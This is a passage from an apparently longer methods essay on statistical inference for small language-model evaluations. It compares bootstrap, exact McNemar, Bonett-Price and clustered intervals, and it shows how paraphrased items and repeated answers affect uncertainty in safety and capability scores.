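One of these checks weakens the case against the formula. The researchers fixed both models' true rates and simulated 3,000 datasets for each combination. When the two rates were equal, the paired formula and the Bayesian method had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method was more reliable only when the true rates differed, by 3 or 8 points. This is probably because an interval that collapses to 0 to 0 still contains the true gap when that gap is zero. False positives can occur only when the true rates are equal, so an interval can have poor coverage overall without producing many of them.

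Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a test in which nobody drew the true rates from a prior. Arawjo chose 12 rates from 2% to 98% and averaged the coverage of 95% intervals for a single model's score over them:

| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
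| BCa bootstrap | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 87.5% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

The percentile bootstrap and the formula were never more than 0.6 points apart, as expected from the arithmetic. The studentized interval did worst, probably because so many redrawn sets had a standard error of zero, even though in theory it should be better than the percentile interval. Seven of the 12 rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, which lowers the averages. When Arawjo drew small sets from real benchmark results instead, the coverage of the percentile bootstrap was 85.5% with 15 items, 90.9% with 30 and 95.3% with 100. Those benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, whereas many safety evaluations have rates closer to 0% or 100%.

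Graded scores cause less trouble. On a five-point scale, the percentile bootstrap already had 92.1% coverage with 15 items.

### Why 500 items gave a better result

Another simulation seems to contradict these findings. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked how often five paired tests find a significant difference between two equally accurate models. Four were versions of McNemar's test: the chi-squared approximation, the same approximation with a correction for small counts, the exact test, and the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The fifth was the percentile bootstrap, which finds a significant difference if the 95% interval excludes zero. Every simulated evaluation had 500 items, the models' accuracy was between 50% and 90%, and the two models' results ranged from uncorrelated to strongly correlated.

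| Test | Largest deviation from a 5% false-positive rate | Median power (target 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, chi-squared | 0.9 points | 79% |
| McNemar, corrected chi-squared | 1.1 points | 76% |
| McNemar, exact | 1.1 points | 76% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.8 points | 79% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.9 points | 79% |

With 1,500 trials per setting, chance moves a measured rate of 5% by about 0.6 points, so a largest deviation of 0.9 points among five settings is no sign of real error. On this evidence, the bootstrap is as good as the standard tests, and Kotawala recommends it for graded scores.

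The two sets of results are compatible because they describe different conditions. With 500 items and accuracies of 50% to 90%, the two models disagree on about 40 to 250 items, depending on the setting, which is enough for the average over those items to follow a bell curve. In the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, the largest sets had 100 items, and many of the true rates were close to 0 or 1, where almost all the answers are the same. Kotawala also measured false positives, for which the true gap is zero, whereas Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for pairs of models whose true rates differed by 33 points on average.

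Other work supports sample size as part of the explanation. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a multiplier bootstrap, which gives the items random weights instead of redrawing them, and found its coverage within 0.6 points of the intended level for sets of 500 or more items. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of interval methods outside language models, found the percentile bootstrap the most robust across settings. But getting intervals that were both reliable and precise took anywhere from tens to thousands of cases. Classifying images took far more cases than outlining structures in them, a task with graded scores.

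In safety evaluations, the reliability of a bootstrap interval for a single score depends on the number of unsafe answers (or of safe ones, if those are rarer), not the total number of items. For a gap between two models, it depends on the number of discordant items. If a model is unsafe on 0.5% of prompts, a set of 500 will contain 2.5 unsafe answers on average, and about 8% of such sets will contain none. When there are none, the bootstrap interval collapses to zero, just as it does with 50 items. Kotawala's simulation does not cover such low rates, so it does not show whether the interval is wide enough for comparing two models that both almost always behave safely.

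### Four items that all point the same way

With only a few discordant items, the bootstrap interval and the exact test can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two models answer 50 items, and they differ on four, with only A unsafe on each. A redrawn set shows no gap only if it contains none of the four. The probability of this is

$$\left(1 - \frac{4}{50}\right)^{50} \approx 1.5\%$$

The chance that a redraw contains none of the four discordant items, and so shows no gap, rises towards $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, as the set grows. Because this chance always stays below 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile of the redrawn gaps lies above zero. The interval here runs from 2 to 16 points, and the analyst would conclude that A is less safe. However, the exact test gives p = 0.125, the smallest value possible with four discordant items and well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

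The exact test correctly reflects what four discordant items can show. The bootstrap redraws only from the observed items, and none of these counts against B, so no resample can favour A. The true population may well contain prompts that favour A, and with only four discordant items it would not be surprising if the set had missed them. The two methods also conflict when the discordant items split 7 to 1, where the exact p-value is 0.070, or 9 to 2, where it is 0.065.

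The bootstrap does not necessarily produce too many false positives overall. Suppose two equally safe models differ on 8% of prompts, which gives an average of four discordant items in 50. The percentile interval will exclude zero in only about 4% of evaluations. It always includes zero when there are three or fewer discordant items, which happens in about 43% of evaluations, and these offset the 12.5% false-positive rate among evaluations with exactly four. The overall rate is a fair defense of the bootstrap, but a reader who has the results knows how many discordant items there were, and if there were four, 12.5% is the more relevant figure.

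*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) compares ways of retrying failed coding tasks rather than different models, but the same statistics apply. Gemma 4 E4B solved 40 of 72 tasks with a single answer, and 45 when it could try once more after failing a public check. Five tasks improved and none got worse. The bootstrap interval for the gain was 1.4 to 13.9 percentage points, but the exact p-value was 0.0625. Rykhtik had decided before collecting the data to judge by exact tests, corrected for four comparisons, and so did not claim an improvement. Rykhtik warns that a bootstrap interval above zero is not independent proof of an improvement.

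The coin-toss model doesn't fit this example perfectly. Gemma got a second attempt only after failing the check, and no correct answer in this set failed it, so a retry could not make any task worse. The model fits better in a second comparison from the same paper, where Ornith 1.5 9B either started afresh or repaired its rejected answer, and either approach could have done better. Repair did worse on five tasks and better on none. The exact p-value was again 0.0625, and the bootstrap interval, from −12.5 to −1.4 points, again excluded zero.

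### An interval for small paired sets

Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals apply to one model's score, so a paired gap needs another method. For yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends an interval by the statisticians Bonett and Price. The analyst adds two imaginary items to the data, one on which only A is unsafe and one on which only B is, and then applies the usual paired calculation. With *b* items on which only A is unsafe and *c* on which only B is, this gives

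$$\tilde p_A = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_B = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

$$\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_A + \tilde p_B - (\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B)^2}{n+2}}$$

The imaginary items ensure that both directions are represented even when all the discordant items go in the same direction, which the bootstrap cannot do. The table applies the formula to the examples above and to Ornith's gain from a fresh attempt compared with a single answer, where six tasks improved and none got worse.

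| Example | Discordant items | Exact p | Percentile bootstrap (points) | Bonett-Price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, no disagreement | 0 to 0 | 1 | 0 to 0 | −5.3 to 5.3 |
| 50 items | 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 2 to 16 | −1.3 to 16.7 |
| Gemma, retry against single answer (72 tasks) | 5 to 0 | 0.0625 | 1.4 to 13.9 | −0.1 to 13.6 |
| Ornith, retry against single answer (72 tasks) | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 2.8 to 15.3 | 0.8 to 15.4 |
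| Invented evaluation (40 items) | 10 to 1 | 0.012 | 7.5 to 37.5 | 5.9 to 37.0 |

In all five rows, the Bonett-Price interval excludes zero exactly when the exact p-value is below 0.05. The first row matters most for safety work, where two models often both pass every item. Two perfect scores on 50 items are still compatible with a gap of about five points in either direction.

Arawjo compared the Bonett-Price interval with more than a dozen others in simulations and on real benchmark results, and its coverage never fell below 90%. No version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage for paired yes-or-no data, even with 100 items, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for sets smaller than that. The Bonett-Price interval also had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorates above about 125 items. That method draws 10,000 parameter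 values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. Fewer of these values fit as the dataset grows, which probably explains the deterioration.

Arawjo pairs the interval with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less strict than the exact test. The mid-p test gives p = 0.0625 when discordant items split 4 to 0 and p = 0.031 when they split 5 to 0, so it would count both of Rykhtik's borderline results as significant. Kotawala's simulation suggests that its false-positive rate is about right when there are many discordant items. With exactly five discordant items, it would give a false positive 6.25% of the time if the models did not differ, so the exact test is safer there.

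Wider intervals make real differences harder to detect, as Arawjo illustrates with a small model that sorted 120 support tickets using eight prompts. Arawjo treated the 120 tickets as the full population, repeatedly drew sets of 20, and compared every pair of prompts. The percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time and the BCa intervals 82%. Bonett-Price intervals, widened to allow for the 28 comparisons, were almost never wrong, but they identified the worst prompt as inferior in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

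## What changes when test items are variants of one another?

Related items make an evaluation look more precise than it is. The 40 items in the invented evaluation come from only ten scenarios, but the paired formula, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap all treated the items as independent. To correct this, an analyst has to measure how closely the variants agree and then draw conclusions from whole scenarios.

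### How much is another paraphrase worth?

Suppose the differences between two models have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two differences from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. The sum over a cluster of *m* items consists of *m* variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, so the variance of the cluster's average is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

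The factor in front is the variance for *m* unrelated items. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, also equals the share of the variation that lies between clusters. It is 0 if paraphrases agree no more than random items do, and 1 if they always give the same result.

In the invented evaluation, the differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.76, estimated by comparing the variation between scenarios with the variation within them. The design effect is $1 + 3 \times 0.76 \approx 3.3$, so the 40 items give about as much information as 12 unrelated ones. Writing more paraphrases of the ten scenarios would hardly help, because no number of them could give more information than 10/0.76, or about 13, unrelated items.

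Pairing does not solve the problem, because the differences between the models' scores are nearly as clustered as the scores. The intraclass correlation is 0.76 for the differences, compared with 0.87 for A's scores and 0.79 for B's. Pairing cancels effects the models share, such as their trouble with scenario 5. But in scenarios 1 and 2 the models differ on all four wordings, and this consistency across wordings inflates the variance of the gap.

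In large clusters, even a tiny correlation can noticeably increase the variance. SORRY-Bench has 21 versions of each unsafe instruction, including the original, so an intraclass correlation of 0.05 would double the variance. Kotawala calculated design effects for neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a capability benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median correlation of the differences within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 1.88. For one pair, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between those two models came mainly from a few subjects.

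### Shuffling single items fails too

Permutation tests and the bootstrap do not assume that data follow a bell curve, but they do assume that items are independent, because they flip or redraw each item separately. Miller points out that related questions violate an assumption of both the bootstrap and the usual formula.

As an extreme case, suppose two models are equally safe overall but disagree on five of ten scenarios, and the four paraphrases of each scenario always give the same result. Each of the five scenarios is equally likely to count against either model, so they split 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 in 12 of 32 cases, or 37.5% of the time. Counted as single items, these splits become 20 to 0 and 16 to 4, and even the second gives p = 0.012. The item-level test therefore has a false positive rate of 37.5% instead of the intended 5%. The item bootstrap has the same false positive rate because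 its interval excludes zero in the same 12 cases.

### Three calculations that keep scenarios whole

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, let $d_{i,c}$ be the difference on item *i* of cluster *c*:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}$$

The two inner sums run over all pairs of items in the same cluster. When variants tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the standard error grows. When variants are unrelated, the products of different items cancel on average and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula. The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate $\rho$ first.

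The inner sums for each cluster equal the square of its total deviation, so the formula is easy to apply by hand. In the invented evaluation, the differences add up to 4, 4, 2 and −1 in the first four scenarios and to 0 in the other six. The average total is 0.9, so the deviations are 3.1, 3.1, 1.1, −1.9 and six times −0.9. Their squares sum to 28.9, and $\sqrt{28.9}/40$ gives a standard error of 13.4 points, compared with 7.6 before. The 95% interval is now −3.8 to 48.8 points, which includes zero.

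That interval is still somewhat too narrow because the formula does not correct for having only ten clusters. The usual small-sample correction multiplies the variance by 10/9, which raises the standard error to 14.2 points. A t-interval with nine degrees of freedom then runs from about −9.5 to 54.5.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability evaluations. Each standard error is for a single model's score, not for the gap between two models. The last column is approximate because it applies the design-effect formula to the average cluster size.

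| Evaluation | What forms a cluster | Items per cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | one question in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

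DROP and RACE-H both consist of questions about passages of text, but correcting for clusters triples the standard error on DROP and barely changes it on RACE-H. An evaluator therefore cannot infer the size of the correction from the test's format. Of the three datasets, MGSM is the most similar to a safety set with reworded prompts, and ignoring the clusters there would give an interval only about half as wide as it should be.

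The second calculation, the cluster bootstrap, resamples scenarios instead of individual items. The analyst draws ten scenarios with replacement and, each time a scenario is drawn, includes all four of its items with both models' scores. For the invented data, the interval runs from −2.5 to 50 points. It just includes zero because about 2.8% of the resampled gaps fall below zero, slightly more than the 2.5% cut off at the lower end. The interval is narrower than the t-interval because percentile intervals are too short in small samples, and this sample has only ten scenarios. Using the more extreme percentiles that Hesterberg suggests for ten draws moves the lower end to −5 points.

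The third is the cluster sign-flip test, in which the analyst tosses one coin per scenario and, on heads, reverses the sign of its total. The six totals of zero drop out. The other four have $2^4 = 16$ patterns of signs. The observed sum is 4 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 9, and only the all-plus pattern gives more. With the two mirror images, four patterns are at least as extreme:

$$p = \frac{4}{16} = 0.25$$

The p-value for single items was 0.012. Even if scenario 4 had also counted against A, the p-value would have fallen only to 0.125. That is the lowest possible value with four discordant scenarios, regardless of how many paraphrases each has. To reach p < 0.05, the models must differ on at least six scenarios.

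| Calculation | Items treated as unrelated | Scenarios kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.6 points | 13.4 points (14.2 corrected) |
| 95% interval from the formula | 7.6 to 37.4 | −3.8 to 48.8 (−9.5 to 54.5 corrected) |
| Percentile bootstrap interval | 7.5 to 37.5 | −2.5 to 50 |
| Sign-flip p-value | 0.012 | 0.25 |

*Objects Without Morphisms* (2026), a study of how language models handle mathematics, used a cluster test because rewrites of one item are not independent. It averaged the results for each item, then flipped the signs of those averages. It tried every sign pattern when there were up to 20 items and used 50,000 random flips when there were more. It computed intervals with a cluster bootstrap over items.

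The cluster sign-flip test is exact, however strongly the paraphrases agree, if the model labels are interchangeable for each scenario as a whole. Equal unsafe rates do not guarantee this, because a scenario's total is a graded score, here from −4 to 4. If one model fails all four wordings of a few scenarios and the other fails one wording of many scenarios, the test can give too many false positives, as it can with averages over repeated answers.

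### When there are only a few clusters

The cluster methods account for related items but create a small-sample problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how serious this problem is for a single model's score on two capability benchmarks.

The first was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in different names and numbers. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, attempting each variant 64 times. The average over all these answers served as the true score. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed and changing only how many templates the problems came from.

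| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The true spread more than tripled from the first row to the last, while the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide. With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true score about half the time, and a report giving only "100 problems" and an error bar would not have revealed this. The cluster bootstrap corrected most of this problem, but with ten templates it still missed three times as often as it should, partly because the templates covered three difficulty levels, which left only three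 or four to redraw in each.

The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and drew 40 tasks at a time. Tasks from one repository have little in common: the median intraclass correlation was only 0.034. Yet the cluster bootstrap collapsed as the number of repositories fell:

| How the 40 tasks were drawn | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
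|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 91% |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 82% |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 53% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% |

The last two rows follow almost directly from the method. With one repository, every redraw is the same set of tasks, so the interval has zero width. With two, a redraw consists of the first repository twice, the second twice, or one of each. The interval therefore runs from the lower repository score to the higher one, and the true score will lie between the scores of two randomly drawn repositories about half the time.

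The ordinary interval, which ignores repositories, still had 83% coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository. So correcting for clustering can reduce coverage more than ignoring it does if there are very few clusters and their items are only weakly related. Miller's formula has the same weakness, because with a single cluster the deviations sum to zero, which makes the standard error zero.

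### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

An evaluation with two scenarios contains almost no information about how much scenarios vary, so Qiu takes that information from somewhere else. The analyst estimates $\rho$ from other results, calculates the ordinary standard error from the current ones, and multiplies:

$$SE_{\text{widened}} = SE_{\text{ordinary}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

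For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the correlation on templates from 15 original questions and tested the result on templates from the other 85. The estimate was typically 0.74. With ten variants per template, a correlation of that size multiplies the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by 2.77, giving 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, where the correlation was estimated from ten other systems' results, coverage was 94% to 95%, even for tasks from a single repository. Estimating the correlation from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten.

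The repair worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. Coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The borrowed correlation was unreliable, ranging from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions were used to estimate it. Safety teams use similar scores when they count a prompt as unsafe if any of several attempts gets a harmful answer, so Qiu's result is a reason to check the repair before relying on it there.

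The source of borrowed data also matters. Qiu first split the templates into two groups within each difficulty level, but later found that most of the original questions in the first group had versions in the second. Splitting by original question instead left the results for ordinary scores unchanged but lowered the coverage for pass@16. An evaluator who borrows data from a pilot study should make sure that no scenario from the pilot appears in the main evaluation in different words.

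To assess a gap between two models, the analyst needs the correlation of the differences in their scores. No study here has tested borrowing that correlation from another comparison, and Kotawala's results suggest that a value borrowed from one pair of models could be badly wrong for another. Across nine pairs tested on the same benchmark with the same 14 subjects, the correlation ranged from slightly below zero to 0.036, giving design effects from 1.0 to 31.5.

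An analyst can at least check how much the conclusion depends on the borrowed correlation. In the invented evaluation, the widened interval excludes zero only if that correlation is below about 0.43. The claim that A is less safe therefore depends on whether results on four paraphrases of a scenario are correlated less strongly than that. A developer with results from earlier models may well be able to judge this.

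Borrowing a correlation is also useful for a model that never fails. If a model answers all 40 items safely, both the cluster methods and the ordinary ones give an interval of 0% to 0%, and the data contain no information about how closely paraphrases agree. The Wilson interval for 40 unrelated items has an upper end of 8.8%. With a borrowed correlation of 0.76, the 40 answers carry as much information as 12 unrelated ones, and the same formula gives an upper end of about 24%. Qiu did not test this use, but 24% reflects the uncertainty better than 8.8% does if the paraphrases are that similar.

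### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists often have data from a few dozen regions or firms and have developed their own methods for few clusters. The best known is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed in 2008. It works in four steps:

1. Fit the model on the assumption that the effect under test is zero, and keep the residuals (what the fitted model leaves unexplained).
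2. For each cluster, draw +1 or −1 at random, and multiply all the residuals in the cluster by it.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values, and recompute the effect divided by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often this ratio is at least as large as the real one.

In a regression with several variables, this procedure differs from a permutation test. For the average of paired differences, it reduces to the cluster sign-flip test. If the true gap is zero, the fitted values are all zero and the residuals are the differences themselves, so step 2 reverses the signs of whole clusters at random.

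The only remaining difference is that step 3 divides by the standard error. If all clusters are the same size, this does not change the p-value, because flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared cluster totals unchanged. Studentizing has no effect on the ordinary sign-flip test for the same reason. The p-value in the invented evaluation is therefore still 0.25.

When clusters differ in size, the standard error also depends on which clusters have which sign, so the two p-values can differ. But four discordant scenarios still give only 16 sign patterns, so switching to the wild cluster bootstrap with signs of +1 and −1 cannot bring the p-value below 0.125. Qiu notes that such methods improve on the plain cluster bootstrap but still rely on the clusters in the sample.

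### A Bayesian model of the clusters

Bowyer and colleagues also tested related items in their simulations of small evaluations. Each simulated model had an overall success rate $\theta$, and each cluster had its own rate scattered around it:

$$\theta_c \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\,\theta,\; d\,(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

A small *d* spreads the clusters far apart, and the intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$. The researchers drew *d* at random from a distribution with mean 1, which makes the correlation about 0.6 on average. Their items were therefore closely related, though less so than Qiu's templates.

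In small sets, neither the ordinary formula nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage. The bootstrap in this experiment resampled individual items rather than whole clusters, so its poor result is not evidence against the cluster bootstrap. Only a Bayesian method with the same cluster structure had the right coverage at all sizes. Like the same paper's paired method, it draws values from the prior, here pairs of $\theta$ and *d*, and weights them by how well they fit the data.

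As in the simulations with unrelated items, the Bayesian method's prior matched the simulated data, which largely explains its success. That match does not explain the clustered formula's failure, which agrees with what Qiu found on real results. Like Qiu's borrowed correlation, the prior on *d* brings in outside information about how much clusters vary. An analyst with earlier results would do better to base the prior on them than to accept an average of 0.6. The Bayesian method covers only one model's score. To cover the gap between models A and B, someone would have to extend it to clusters in which items can count against A, B or neither.

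### How much difference does it make in published results?

Accounting for related test items sometimes changes very little. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four language models proposed research ideas for 200 groups of papers, and a judge compared every pair of proposals within each group, giving 1,200 comparisons. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, equivalent to design effects of about 1.2 to 1.6. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples with either method, because most of the gaps between them were large.

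Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, measured how extra training changed four models' understanding of Arabic proverbs and idioms. They tested each item on every model with three random seeds, and kept all of an item's measurements together when resampling. The intraclass correlations were below 0.08, and this correction changed the intervals only modestly. But their clusters were repeated measurements of the same item rather than reworded versions of it, so the result is little evidence that the correction would also be modest for a test with four paraphrases per scenario.

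In other cases, grouping the items changes the conclusion. In *When Should LLMs Reason?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 23,061 items from 15 benchmarks to test a method for deciding when a language model should reason step by step. For Llama-3.2-3B, the method was less accurate than always reasoning. A bootstrap over single items gave p = 0.001, but a sign-flip test on the 15 benchmark differences gave p = 0.13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two p-values were 0.001 and 0.54. For two other models, the loss was significant by both tests.

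Clustering accounts for only part of that contrast. The item bootstrap gives large benchmarks more weight, while the sign-flip test weights all 15 equally, and this difference alone changed Llama-3.2-3B's loss from 1.32 to 0.88 points. Whenever clusters differ in size, an analyst has to decide whether to average over items or over clusters before choosing a test. A sign-flip test can use either average, by flipping the signs of cluster totals for the first or of cluster averages for the second.

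The first test is also about whether the loss would persist with new items from the same 15 benchmarks, while the second is about whether it would persist on new benchmarks. Both p-values are correct, but the second question is harder, and 15 benchmarks are a small sample for answering it.

### Choosing the unit to redraw

By the same reasoning, the clusters are the parts of an evaluation that would be new if someone built it again from scratch. A team would write new scenarios, so scenarios are clusters. It would probably keep the same list of risk categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, so these are fixed parts of the design. An analyst who resamples whole categories is asking whether the gap between models would hold for kinds of harm that the evaluation leaves out. That can be a sensible question, but six or eight categories are nearly always too few to answer it.

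Qiu shows how easily an analyst can confuse the two. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has no templates, so Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. When each draw took whole groups, the design-effect formula predicted the extra spread fairly well, 3.1 times against a measured 2.9. An analyst could mistake this for clear evidence of clustering, but the extra spread came from changing the mix of subjects and levels, which stays the same in a real evaluation with a fixed design. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, the ordinary intervals had 99% coverage.

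Test items often belong to nested groups. For example, several paraphrases may come from one scenario, and several scenarios from one template. The safest unit to resample is the largest group that a new version of the test would replace, because resampling whole templates also accounts for any correlation among the scenarios and paraphrases inside them. GSM-Symbolic has one easier and two harder sets of templates, all derived from the same 100 questions, so treating each template as a separate cluster would miss that link. In AgentHarm, the unit is the base behaviour, which gives 110 clusters of four tasks. XSTest's harmless and unsafe prompts share sentence templates, so an analysis that compares models on both kinds together should keep each template's prompts in one cluster.

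Many published sets don't say where their items came from, so the analyst has to reconstruct the groups from the text, for example by grouping prompts that share most of their words or ask for the same harmful thing. More than one grouping is worth trying. Kotawala did this for the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro, to see how many would need more items than the benchmark has for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size.

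| Grouping of the 12,032 questions | Pairs that would need more items (of 9) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| 4 levels of difficulty | 9 |

The random groups, included as a check, should give the same answer as no grouping, and they did. The last row deserves less weight than the others. Kotawala sorted the questions by how many of the same ten models answered them correctly, so the groups depend on the results under test, and any new version of the benchmark would again contain easy and hard questions. Groups for a safety evaluation should be based on the prompts alone, before anyone looks at which models failed on which prompts.

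If reasonable groupings lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should report the range. Miller suggests stating the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which is easy and would show readers that "40 items" means ten scenarios. None of these groupings works when the same few wordings recur in every scenario, because the items are then linked across scenarios as well as within them.

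The better remedy is to write more distinct scenarios before testing starts, rather than more variants of each. Qiu estimates that 40 programming tasks from two repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. On GSM-Symbolic, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%, whereas doubling the number of templates would reduce it by almost 30%. A team that can run 40 safety prompts will usually learn more about the gap between two models from 40 scenarios with one wording each than from ten scenarios with four wordings each.

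## How should repeated answers, prompt wordings and judges be resampled?

An analyst who has several answers per item should resample whole items, keeping each item's answers together. Prompt wordings and judges are harder to handle because a single wording or judge can affect every item, and resampling items cannot reveal an error that they all share.

### Noise from the items and noise from the answers

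A model's score varies partly because another set of items might have been easier or harder, and partly because the model may answer the same item differently next time. With *N* unrelated items and *K* answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of the items' true unsafe rates, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance among answers to the same item, averaged over the items. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding answers per item reduces only the second.

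Suppose one model has a 10% chance of answering any prompt unsafely, while another always answers the same tenth of the prompts unsafely and the rest safely. With one answer to each of 100 prompts, both scores have a standard error of 3 points. With ten answers to each prompt, the standard error falls to about 1 point for the first model but stays at 3 for the second.

The formula also works for the gap between two models if the variances are those of the differences. Pairing removes much of the item noise, because models tend to fail on the same items, but it cannot remove answer noise, because each model's answers vary independently. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise usually exceeds the item noise left after pairing. On HumanEval, pairing lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8, and averaging many answers as well lowers it to between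 2 and 4. For two training runs that started from the same model, the item noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of the answer noise, measured in standard errors. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer.

All of this evidence comes from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether other evaluations behave the same way.

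### How often is a single answer misleading?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random its word choices are). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

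For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common of each prompt's 20 labels as correct. A single answer's label differed from it 7.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed and the comparison was with the majority label of five answers, a single answer's label differed 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These two figures are slightly too low because the single answer was one of the five. The unstable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the copyright prompts, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

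An error of 7.5% per prompt shifts the overall unsafe rate by less than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. One answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average unsafe rate, and further answers only make it more precise. They may add less precision in safety tests than in Wang's benchmarks. Larsen's figures for Llama imply that answer noise makes up at most about 8% of the variance of a refused-or-not score at temperature 0, and at most about 37% at temperature 1. Even at 37%, ten answers per prompt would narrow the interval for Llama's score by less than a fifth. The interval for the gap between two models could narrow more, depending on how much item noise pairing removes.

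The majority label is also a poor basis for a safety score. A model that answers every prompt unsafely 30% of the time would have an unsafe rate of 0% by majority vote, but a user who asked it the same question a few times would probably get an unsafe answer. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one fully compliant answer. In 69% of them, a user would need five attempts or fewer on average to get such an answer.

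### Four ways to redraw repeated answers

The job-search company Indeed simulated a model that labels items correctly 70% of the time and compared ways of bootstrapping its repeated answers. The table shows results from 2,000 simulated evaluations, each with 200 items and five answers per item.

| What each redraw contains | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole items, each with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
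| Items, then five answers redrawn within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Items, then one answer drawn from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Items, each reduced to its most common answer | 0% | 8.9 points |

The first method is a cluster bootstrap with the item as the cluster. It gives the same result as averaging each item's answers and redrawing the averages, and it captures both kinds of noise. Answer noise already contributes exactly the $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}/K$ in the formula to the variance of the item averages. Redrawing the answers within each item adds almost the same amount again, so the second interval is too wide.

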